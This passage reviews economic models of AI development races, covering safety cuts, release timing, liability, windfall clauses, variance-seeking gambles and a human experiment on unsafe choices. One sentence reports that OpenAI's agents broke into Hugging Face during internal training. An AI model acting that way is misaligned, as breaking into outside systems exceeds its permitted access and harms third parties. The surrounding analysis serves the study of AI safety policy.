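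Polborn's more worrying result is that a sufficiently decisive contest, in which a slight technical advantage nearly guarantees winning, leads all players to drop every restriction they can, however little they value the prize. A modest prize can therefore be as harmful as a huge one. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of restriction the group can sustain, because the others gain nothing by being stricter than that player.

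The models reach different conclusions about the number of competitors because they make different assumptions about what an extra competitor does. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra competitor narrows the leader's lead. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it pulls a fixed pool of resources toward speed. In Polborn's model, it makes any single player's advantage less likely to matter. A merger that reduced five developers to two would therefore reduce the danger in the first two models but could increase it in Polborn's.

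### Releasing now or waiting

Choi and colleagues study when developers choose to release their models. Two developers each have a model that is unsafe with probability λ, and each can release it in either of two periods. A developer with a safe model and no competitor earns 1 unit per period. An unsafe model does harm as soon as it is released, costs its developer L in liability, and then leaves the market. A developer that waits can use the first period for testing. If only one developer releases early and its model is safe, it keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half, after the other enters. If both release at the same time, they split the market's profits and liabilities.

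The simplest case is perfect testing, in which waiting removes all the risk. Releasing early then has two effects on a developer's profit. The first-period payoff is

E = (1 − λ) − λL

which Choi and colleagues assume is negative, so that early release loses money in itself. Against this stands the gain from a head start,

G = δ × (chance that both models are safe) × (k − ½)

where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. The head start pays only if both models are safe, because an unsafe rival would never reach the market.

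If G is larger than the loss |E|, each developer releases early whatever the other does, and both are worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If G is less than half of |E|, both wait. Between those values, each developer does what it expects the other to do.

The following example shows all three outcomes. Each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the liability is 4.5, and the two periods have equal weight, so early release loses 0.1 on average. The chance that both models are safe is 72%. The table gives one developer's expected profit for three sizes of first-mover advantage.

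| Share the first mover keeps | Both wait | Both release early | It releases early alone | It waits while the rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.37 | Both wait or both release early |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.22 | Both release early |

In the 60% row, a developer does better by waiting if it expects its rival to wait (0.44 against 0.41), and by releasing early if it expects its rival to do so (0.39 against 0.37). Choi and colleagues attribute the early release to a fear of missing out. A developer loses less by releasing early when its rival does too, because the two then share the first-period loss. If each developer had convincing evidence that the other would wait, the rush could stop without any change in the prize. At 80%, such evidence would make no difference, because releasing early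 gives the higher payoff even when the rival waits.

A race is also more likely when the two models have similar flaws, as they may if both companies use similar methods. Similar models are more likely to both be safe, which is when a head start is an advantage.

Competition can also make developers release later than is best for them. If two models have exactly the same flaws, both companies learn from one release whether their technology is safe, so each would like the other to go first. Suppose there is a 25% chance that both models are unsafe, a liability of 4, a test that finds 80% of unsafe models, and a first mover that keeps 55% of the market. Each developer's expected payoff is 0.25 if both release early and about 0.20 if both wait. If only one releases early, it expects 0.16 and the one that waits expects 0.34. Each developer therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other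 does, so both wait even though they would earn more if both released early.

Developers rush to release when the chance of an unsafe model is low, and wait for each other when it is higher. When it is higher still, early release would be unprofitable even if they cooperated. A race to the bottom is therefore most likely when the models seem fairly safe. Waiting for a rival to go first reduces developers' profits, but the public may be better off, because Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best if nobody releases early.

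All of this assumes that a developer can withdraw an unsafe model and stop the damage. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but much less so for an open-weight model, which other people can keep running after its developer withdraws it. If withdrawal is impossible, a developer that discovers the danger through an early release learns of it too late to protect itself.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

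The models discussed so far show the direction of the effect but not its size, which Gan (2026) tries to estimate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three developers start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Faster capability research leaves less time to learn how to make the later, more dangerous models safe. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out what all three stood to gain.

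Finishing early makes a developer more likely to win the commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is about 2.718 and κ measures how decisive a head start is. Gan's value for κ is 0.075. At that value, a developer that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

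The racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares them with developers under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff. Under this rule, they put 0.06% into capability research and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The gap arises because a racing developer demands much more in return for a month's delay. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worth accepting if it reduces the total hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.25%, which is the monthly cost of receiving the reward later. A developer in the race accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

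N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the 0.25% monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, which Gan sets at one half. The first term is 0.75%, because each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The second term adds 7.5% for the contest, because a developer that delays gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

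Gan then works out how much of the extra risk of catastrophe would disappear without the contest. The answer depends on whether the contest or the developers' disregard for shared danger goes first:

- If Gan makes the prize independent of speed and changes nothing else, the risk falls from 75% to 12%. That closes 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91%.
- If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33% with the contest still running. Removing the contest after that closes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

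The two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates is three times as responsive to any reward for speed, so removing either force also removes much of the other's effect. Neither order of removal is more correct, so Gan also reports the average. He repeats the calculation for a case in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

| Share of the added risk due to the contest | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
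|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the lower-risk case, the gap is smaller, at 21 points. On average, the contest accounts for less than half of it, and the disregard for shared danger accounts for more.

Gan acknowledges that the contest's share of the threshold depends largely on how fast he assumes developers go. He assumed that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research, then chose the κ that makes them do so, rather than measuring how decisive the real contest is. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3%, and impatience and disregard for shared danger explain only 0.75% of that. Gan attributes the rest to the contest. But real developers might go that fast because they think the danger is small, or because better models bring in revenue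 before the race ends, which the model's payoffs leave out. Under this method, Gan would still attribute the effect of those motives to competition for the prize.

If the assumed risk at full speed is below about 12%, developers don't choose the 50% share at any value of κ. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, but these aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a fast race. His figures of 18 months and 75% are judgments about a scenario, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

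The percentages are less informative than how they change when Gan varies one feature of the model and holds the rest fixed. If the contest is half as decisive, developers put 8% into research and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they put in the maximum of 95% and the risk rises to 81%. Adding developers also raises the risk, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five. Gan's result on the number of developers is therefore consistent with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result and contradicts Polborn's. It does not hold in general, because each developer may slow down as the field grows if every newcomer adds its own danger.

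### When customers and liability reward safety

In these models, safety does nothing to help a developer sell its product. Critics of the race-to-the-bottom argument reply that customers want reliable AI models and courts punish careless companies, so stronger competition should produce more safety. A bank won't buy an AI model that leaks its clients' records, and a developer whose model deletes a customer's files will lose that customer to a rival.

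Armstrong and colleagues' race can accommodate this reply with one change. Suppose that a fraction q of each unit of safety comes back as extra appeal to customers, so that a developer's score is c − (1 − q)s. To overtake, the laggard now has to cut its safety by more than Δ/(1 − q) below the leader's, and the leader's safety becomes

s = Δ/((1 − q)e), up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety was 0.5. If customers offset half of the disadvantage that safety creates in the race, the leader's safety rises to 1. If they offset all of it or more, a larger prize gives a developer no reason to cut safety.

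The reply therefore depends on how much of their safety work developers can expect customers to reward. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts the reply for many kinds of accident, and points out that safety work is often hard to separate from work on product quality. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. But the paper argues that developers neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites as evidence a growing number of reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

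The difference is largely in what a buyer can see. If a company gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a month, and the agent does serious damage once in 200 tasks, the company will see this about five times in the first month and can switch to another developer. If the agent does serious damage once in 10 million tasks, the company would wait more than 800 years, on average, to see it. The company can't tell this agent from one that is ten times safer, so it has no reason to pay more for the safer one. But across all the developer's customers, the agent might carry out 10 million tasks a day, and so do serious damage about once a day.

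Buyers also have little reason to pay for protection that benefits other people. A company that uses a model to write marketing copy loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers.

Liability can make developers account for harms that customers ignore. In the earlier example from Choi and colleagues' model, where the first mover keeps 80% of the market, both developers release early when liability is 4.5 units. Both would wait if liability were above about 6.2 units, because the expected loss from an early release would then be more than twice the gain from a head start. This supports the critics, at least when a court can trace the harm to one developer and that developer can pay for it.

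Choi and colleagues also show that liability can be too high. A developer keeps only part of the benefit from a safe model, because its users also gain, so it would be too cautious if it had to pay for all the harm from an unsafe one. For a developer without rivals, the right liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the users' benefit for each unit of profit. If users gain 2 units for every unit of profit, the developer should pay for a third of the harm. With two developers, even this liability won't prevent a race if the first-mover advantage is large enough.

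Liability works least well against the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a developer worth 100 units could halve a 1% chance of an accident costing 1,000 units, the expected benefit to society would be 5 units, but the developer's own expected saving would be at most 0.5 units. In a catastrophe that ruins every developer, there may be nobody left to sue or to pay damages.

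Competition is therefore most likely to reduce frequent failures that hurt the customer, and least likely to reduce rare disasters and harm to outsiders, which are the dangers the race models describe. A developer could make its systems steadily more reliable in everyday use and still neglect those dangers, so good reliability figures would not refute the models.

### Remedies that act on the prize

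If the prize drives developers to hurry, one remedy is to make it smaller. A windfall clause is a binding promise, made before anyone knows who will win, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. For example, a developer might agree to hand over a rising share of its profits once they exceed a certain fraction of the world's economic output. The promise costs little when a developer makes it, because few companies expect to earn that much.

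The effect on safety of taking part of the prize from the winner depends on who receives the money. In the winner-takes-all case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the winner pays 20% of the prize to the laggard, the winner keeps 0.8 and the laggard gets 0.2. The value of e, which is the gap between their payoffs as a share of the winner's payoff, then falls from 1 to 0.75, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 would raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.4. If the 20% went to a charity that neither developer cared about, the prize would shrink but safety would stay the same, because losing would still be as bad as a disaster and the laggard would be as willing to gamble as before.

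A smaller prize can reduce the risk of catastrophe, even without any payment to rivals, if developers have something else to lose. In Gan's model, each developer has a business that survives unless there is a catastrophe. When the prize is worth three times as much as that business, developers use 50% of their computing power for research, and the risk is 75%. When the prize is worth only as much as the business, research falls to about 8% and the risk to 49%. When it is worth nine times as much, research rises to the 95% limit and the risk to 81%. Gan does not study windfall clauses, but a clause would have to take two-thirds of the prize to lower the risk from 75% to 49%, which is far more than a developer would be likely to promise voluntarily.

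A windfall clause also does not apply to ordinary profits. It might reduce the pressure to rush for a developer that hopes to dominate the world economy, but not for one that fears losing customers next quarter. And it has to be enforceable against a company that has just become extremely rich and powerful.

Another remedy is a rule that keeps the prize but prevents developers from competing for it through speed. Gan's common rule does this by setting the same limit for all developers, so a developer that obeys loses time but doesn't fall behind. If only one developer cuts its research to that limit, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This is about a quarter of the reduction that the limit would bring if it applied to everyone.

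Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that if one developer can convincingly commit itself to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large but speed up if it is smaller. His baseline case is exactly on the border between the two, and there the rivals slow down only if one developer slows down a lot.

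A promise to obey a common limit would not hold without enforcement, because each developer would still gain by secretly speeding up. Developers that agree on a pace may also violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to coordinate on prices or output. Gan thinks regulators can distinguish a limit on research from an agreement on prices or output, but he does not claim an exemption would be harmless. His model also leaves out foreign developers, whom a domestic rule would not bind.

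Sharing research would also remove the contest. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

The most prominent recent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, use an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not address the pace of development.

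Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because every developer still gains as much as before from moving faster. But it could lead developers to do more safety work. He estimates that if all of them raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger, but developers would respond to the added safety by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, he estimates the risk would be 4%.

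A fall of 21 points would still be a large gain from a voluntary agreement, if audits led developers to do five times as much safety research. Gan's model cannot show whether they would, because it does not include the audits. It also leaves out any release delays caused by an auditor's findings. An auditor with the power to hold back a dangerous AI model would affect a developer's speed as well as its safety work, but the accord sets no penalty for a developer that releases the model anyway.

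## When does competing for rank reward a gamble?

In the race models, a developer that cuts safety gains a known amount of speed. Other choices are less predictable. A new training method might produce a far better model than the usual one, or it might waste months of computing power. If rewards depend only on rank, a developer may choose the new method even if its average result is no better. Economists call this variance-seeking. Their theory comes from mathematical models of fund managers, research races and sports. These models describe what a calculating contestant would do and don't measure how AI developers behave.

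### Why a laggard wants a wider spread

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model, and the laggard expects to finish one unit of performance behind. Neither knows exactly how its own model will turn out. Each result follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of results fall within one unit of the average. If the expected gap is Δ and the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, then

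P(laggard wins) = Φ(−Δ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Here the laggard wins 24% of the time.

If the laggard switches to a method with the same average but three times the standard deviation, its chance of winning rises to about 38%. Its good results become much better and its bad ones much worse, but the worse results don't hurt it because it would have lost anyway. The same switch lowers the leader's chance from 76% to 62%.

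The laggard would still gain from the wider spread if the new method lowered its average by up to 1.2 units. It would also accept an added chance f of an accident that forfeits the prize, as long as f is below about 36%. It would then win (1 − f) × 38% of the time, which is more than 24%.

That limit is so high because the laggard has nothing else to lose. If it also owned a business worth as much as the prize, and the accident would destroy both, the limit would fall to about 10%. Neither figure includes the harm to anyone else.

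*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The risk they would accept depends largely on how bad they think second place is. For example, if the accident would ruin both sides and the laggard values a rival's safe success at 40% of its own, it would accept a risk of at most about 13%.

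The laggard benefits when the gap between the two results varies more, and this variation also depends on how similar its methods are to the leader's. If it copies the leader closely, both models tend to turn out well or badly together. With a correlation of 0.9 between the results and standard deviations of 1, the laggard wins only about 1% of the time, compared with 24% when the results are independent. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, showed that a laggard may therefore choose a less promising line of research because it differs from the leader's. This choice leaves the laggard further behind on average but gives it a better chance of overtaking. An AI developer that distills the leader's model can close most of a gap but has little chance of passing the leader.

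### More rivals make everyone a gambler

If one of two equal contestants triples the spread of its results, each still wins half the time. Among ten equal contestants, one that triples its spread raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 31%. It has to beat the best of nine rivals, whose result averages about 1.5 units above the mean, so an average result would usually lose. Even if the gamble lowered its average by two units, it would still win about 13% of the time.

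If all ten contestants gamble, each again has a 10% chance of winning. But a contestant that stays cautious while the other nine gamble wins only about 1% of the time, so each has a reason to gamble if the others do.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, model a contest in which equally able fund managers choose how much risk to take in each of two periods, up to a limit. The manager with the highest total return wins the only prize. With two managers, whoever leads after the first period takes no more risk, and the other takes as much as possible. With three or more, everyone takes maximum risk in the first period, because only the leader at the end of it can protect a lead in the second. The leader does so only if the lead is large enough.

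The table applies this reasoning to the earlier example. Every rival has already tripled its standard deviation to 3, and the leader chooses between 1 and 3.

| Rivals | Size of lead | Leader's chance at a standard deviation of 1 | Leader's chance at a standard deviation of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 unit | 62% | 59% |
| Two | 1 unit | 40% | 43% |
| Two | 3 units | 69% | 63% |

A leader with one rival should be cautious. If it has two rivals, a one-unit lead is no longer safe because either rival might get lucky, so the leader does better by gambling too. It should be cautious again once its lead reaches three units.

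AI looks more like the middle row than the first. Several developers are close to the frontier and the lead changes often, so being ahead gives a developer little reason to be cautious. But Chen and colleagues assume that extra risk carries no penalty and that there is only one prize. Both assumptions make gambling look better than it would to a company with products to protect.

### What happens to effort, and why leaders sometimes gamble

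Contestants can also choose how hard to work. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let them choose both the average and the spread of their results, and found that they take excessive risk and put in little effort. The earlier example helps to explain why. When two equal contestants have standard deviations of 1, one that works hard enough to raise its average by one unit increases its chance of winning from 50% to 76%. When both have standard deviations of 3, the same work raises it only to 59%. Luck then has more effect on who wins and effort has less, so both contestants can work less.

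Effort here means work that reliably improves performance, which is different from safety effort. Hvide's remedy was to give the top prize to the most moderate result instead of the highest. A firm could reward its own staff this way, but nobody can make users prefer the most average AI model.

Two contestants may also take less risk than Hvide predicts if both are overconfident. According to *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), each then believes it is the favourite and that luck would lower its chance of winning. An AI developer that overrates its own research might likewise avoid gambles because it wrongly believes it is the favourite.

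Hvide's contest ends with a prize, whereas AI developers earn money continuously from their current position. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson model two players who receive a continuous reward that rises with their relative position, between a lower and an upper bound. The players' choices change the spread of their future positions but not the average. Patient players are cautious when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. This is partly because the bounds leave a player near the top with little more to gain and a lot to lose, and a player near the bottom with little left to lose. When neither is far ahead, both may take risks.

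Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the follower takes more risk than the leader in a research race with no end. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* also found that the follower is more likely to take the riskier path, although the leader invests more overall.

The pattern can reverse when both contestants can take the same gamble. Taylor (2003), in *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments*, analysed two funds that each choose between a risky and a riskless investment. According to Chen and colleagues, he found that the leading fund takes more risk, the opposite of the standard result.

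To see how this can happen, suppose that both funds can buy the same share or hold cash. If they choose the same thing, the gap between them doesn't change and the leader wins. The laggard therefore wants to differ from the leader, and the leader wants to match the laggard. Suppose also that shares usually beat cash:

- If only the laggard buys shares, it has a 40% chance of overtaking.
- If only the leader buys shares, they fall far enough for the laggard to overtake 20% of the time.

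A predictable choice would give the other fund an advantage, so each fund chooses at random, with odds the other cannot exploit. The leader has to buy shares two-thirds of the time, because if it bought them less often, the laggard would always buy them and overtake more often. The laggard buys them only one-third of the time and wins about 13% of these contests.

The AI equivalent of such a share is a research bet that any developer can make, such as adopting a published training method. If a laggard adopts the method, a leader can protect its position by adopting it too, even if it would rather have waited. Both companies' models then share any hidden flaw in the method. A leader can't copy a secret method, so it lacks this defence against one.

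### How the division of prizes changes the gamble

The gamble in the field of ten helps a contestant only because the prize is scarce. If every contestant except the last received an equal prize, tripling the spread would lower a contestant's chance of a prize from 90% to 69%, and all ten would prefer caution. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler similarly found that contestants take more risk when a smaller proportion of them win prizes, a result cited in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024).

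In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) studied every way to divide a fixed amount of prize money. Each player has a private score that moves up and down at random, and the player decides when to stop. A player whose score reaches zero is bankrupt. The final scores determine each player's rank and reward. The table uses their equations for ten players whose scores start at 1 and have no upward or downward trend.

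| Who shares the prize money | Highest possible final score | Players who finish below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First place only | 10 | 60% |
| Top five, equally | 2 | 25% |
| All but last, equally | 1.1 | 1% |

The average final score is 1 in all three rows. When only first place is rewarded, players gamble for a small chance of a very high score, and most lose nearly everything they started with. If scores tend to fall over time, the average falls too, because players who hope to win keep playing longer.

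Nutz and Zhang also found that winner-takes-all rewards always produce the highest expected top score. This gambling might therefore be welcome to someone who uses only the best AI model, but not to anyone exposed to every developer's failures.

Sharing the rewards more evenly might also make contestants try less hard, depending on the type of contest. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) found that the division of prizes doesn't affect effort when contestants choose their own risk, so more even rewards would then reduce gambling without reducing effort. But in models where contestants can't choose their risk, the division of prizes does affect effort.

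The second-place AI developer still earns large revenues, so today's market is closer to the middle row of the table than to the first. But a developer that expects one company to dominate the market later may act as if only first place will pay.

### Gambles on capability and gambles on harm

An untested training method and a shortened round of safety tests are different kinds of gamble. The training method widens the range of how capable the model might be. Shortening the tests leaves the model's capability unchanged and brings its release forward by a fairly predictable amount. It mainly widens the range of harm the model might cause, because dangers the tests would have found may remain. A developer that is behind gains nothing from this added uncertainty about harm in itself, and accepts it only to get something that improves its chance of winning, such as an earlier release or a bolder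 training run.

A developer takes both gambles at once when it uses a new method that changes how a model behaves as well as how well it performs. The developer designs its tests and safeguards around failures it has already seen, so they may miss new ones.

A gamble that succeeds can also be dangerous. Suppose a model that turns out at least three units better than expected would have abilities its developer has no safeguards for. The chance of that is about 0.1% if the standard deviation of the result is 1, and about 16% if it is 3. A gamble that fails creates a different danger, because a developer that has lost months on it may cut the next model's tests to make up time.

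The gamble on capability stays separate from the gamble on safety if the developer can examine the new model before anyone uses it. It can discard the model if the method fails, keep selling the old one, and lose only time and computing power. If the method succeeds, the developer can still test the model fully. Suppose full testing would put the laggard in the first example another half-unit behind. If it triples its spread and also does the testing, it wins 32% of the time, up from 24% when it does neither. So a laggard can take a large risk on capability without taking one on safety, although it would win more often, 38% of the time, if it skipped the tests.

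This separation works less well if training itself is dangerous. A model can cause harm during internal training and evaluation, before its developer has decided whether to release it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Close races and lopsided races

The race models and the variance models seem to disagree about when a contest is most dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is least safe when a rival is close behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found something similar in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing to build a dangerous military technology. States that discover they are close in capability cut safety drastically, while those that are far apart compete less. In most of the variance models, however, the main concern is the contestant that has fallen behind.

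Both can be right because they describe different choices. In a race model, giving up safety is a shortcut that moves a developer forward by a known amount. In a variance model, a gamble widens the spread of a developer's results without changing the average. The table shows a developer's chance of beating a single rival whose standard deviation is 1. The shortcut moves the developer forward by half a unit, and the gamble triples the developer's standard deviation.

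| Developer's position | Neither | Shortcut | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit ahead | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Level | 50% | 64% | 50% |
| 1 unit behind | 24% | 36% | 38% |
| 3 units behind | 2% | 4% | 17% |
| 6 units behind | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |

A shortcut helps most when the two developers are level, because a small step is then most likely to change the winner. A gamble doesn't help a developer that is level, and it helps most when a developer is about two units behind. A developer one unit behind has good reason to do either, and doing both would give it a 44% chance of winning.

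Developers are therefore more likely to rush testing in a close race and to use untried methods in a lopsided one. Using untried methods is a safety problem only to the extent that those methods are dangerous. The race models leave out the option of choosing a wider spread of outcomes, and most variance models leave out disasters that hurt everyone.

Gambles on capability can weaken the temptation to take shortcuts. If two evenly matched developers both gamble, so that their capabilities have standard deviations of 3 rather than 1, a half-unit shortcut raises a developer's chance of ranking first from 50% to only 55%, instead of 64%. Gambling makes the contest less decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that less decisive races are usually safer.

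Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and found that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it has caught up, unless it is capable and hostility between the rivals is intense. In that case, it may use the technology while it is still behind.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two contestants who pay a running cost for as long as they compete. Each can make steady progress or take a risky step, and the leader may win the whole prize at any moment. The laggard takes the risky step, however poor the step's average return, until the gap reaches a certain size, and then it quits for good. Without the risky option, it would quit as soon as it fell slightly behind.

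The laggard stays in the race longer when the prize is larger relative to the running cost, but not in proportion. If the risky step has the same average return as steady progress, Liu's equations imply that raising the ratio of the leader's expected monthly winnings to one contestant's monthly cost from 10 to 100 only doubles the gap at which the laggard quits. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a laggard's withdrawal can make a race safer because the leader no longer has to hurry. But just before the laggard quits, the leader may start to gamble as well. Liu found that it does so when the risky step has a slightly better average return than steady progress, because a lucky result would push the laggard out.

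Only the costs a developer would save by quitting matter. A developer already bound by long contracts for computing power would save little, so on Liu's reasoning it would have to fall much further behind before it stopped gambling than a company that could simply stop spending.

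## What do people and language models do in contests like these?

In the race and gambling models, contestants work out which option is best for them and choose it. People may instead misjudge the odds or copy each other, so researchers have put people, and more recently language models, into small contests with a rival, a prize and a risky option. Economists have also studied fund managers and farmers who compete for rank. This evidence is about actual behaviour, but none of it comes from AI developers.

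### A race between pairs of strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the race models into a two-player game. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices, earnings, risk and progress. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds.

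The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and the other won nothing. If they tied, they split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6.

Players who won or tied the race risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in it, but only if they had chosen Unsafe at least once. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the player's group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

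The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round.

### What the choices were worth

The table shows a player's average earnings over nine rounds from always choosing Safe or always choosing Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Always Safe against a Safe rival | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Always Safe against an Unsafe rival | Always Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
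|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. Choosing Unsafe lowers the rival's earnings, but two Unsafe players still earn slightly more each than two Safe players (61.2 units against 59). Two Safe players earn more only when the maximum risk is above about 13%.

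At 60%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, much as developers in Choi and colleagues' model may release early only because they expect a rival to do so. At 90%, playing Safe is far better than playing Unsafe if the rival plays Safe, and only 1.4 units worse if the rival plays Unsafe.

A player can also mix the two choices. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step, which is enough to take the whole prize because the prize depends only on rank. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe move in nine carries a risk of only 10%, so this strategy earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

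Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player can choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on. The player finishes half a step behind and loses the prize, but keeps 16.6 units with no risk. When the maximum risk is 90%, this is better than matching the rival in every round, which yields 6.8 units.

This last strategy works because the loser in the game doesn't suffer setbacks, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe for the extra income without danger. An AI developer in second place does face this danger, because its model can still cause an accident.

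### The rival's last move mattered more than the risk

Fernández Domingos and Han published their hypotheses before they collected data, so they could not fit them to the results. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected each person's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. Their attitude to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand by asking them to pick one of six gambles, did not predict their choices in the race.

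The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This is significantly more than in the other groups in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis accounts for players' sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. Besides facing different risks, the groups took part at different times and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

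Payoffs alone would suggest a much stronger response to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population whose members tend to copy strategies that earn more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this simulation in *Humans Are More Diverse*. When members copy success reliably, they choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels. The simulation fits the real players best when copying is so unreliable that a member comparing two strategies adopts the one that earns 50 units more only 62% of the time.

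After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Such patterns are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one version of the analysis, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. But the analysis the researchers had planned in advance gives a smaller effect. It accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout the race. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the chance would rise from 50% to only 57%, and this result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players responding to each other's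 moves.

### Did falling behind make people less safe?

The evidence on race position is even weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han's most detailed analysis estimates how a player's lead relates to their next choice, depending on what both players did in the previous round. The table gives these estimates as the change in the odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) for each extra step of lead.

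| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

Players who are ahead tend to be more cautious if they have just chosen Safe, and less cautious if they have just chosen Unsafe. The 26% reduction is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. In a simpler analysis that ignores how these factors combine, leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

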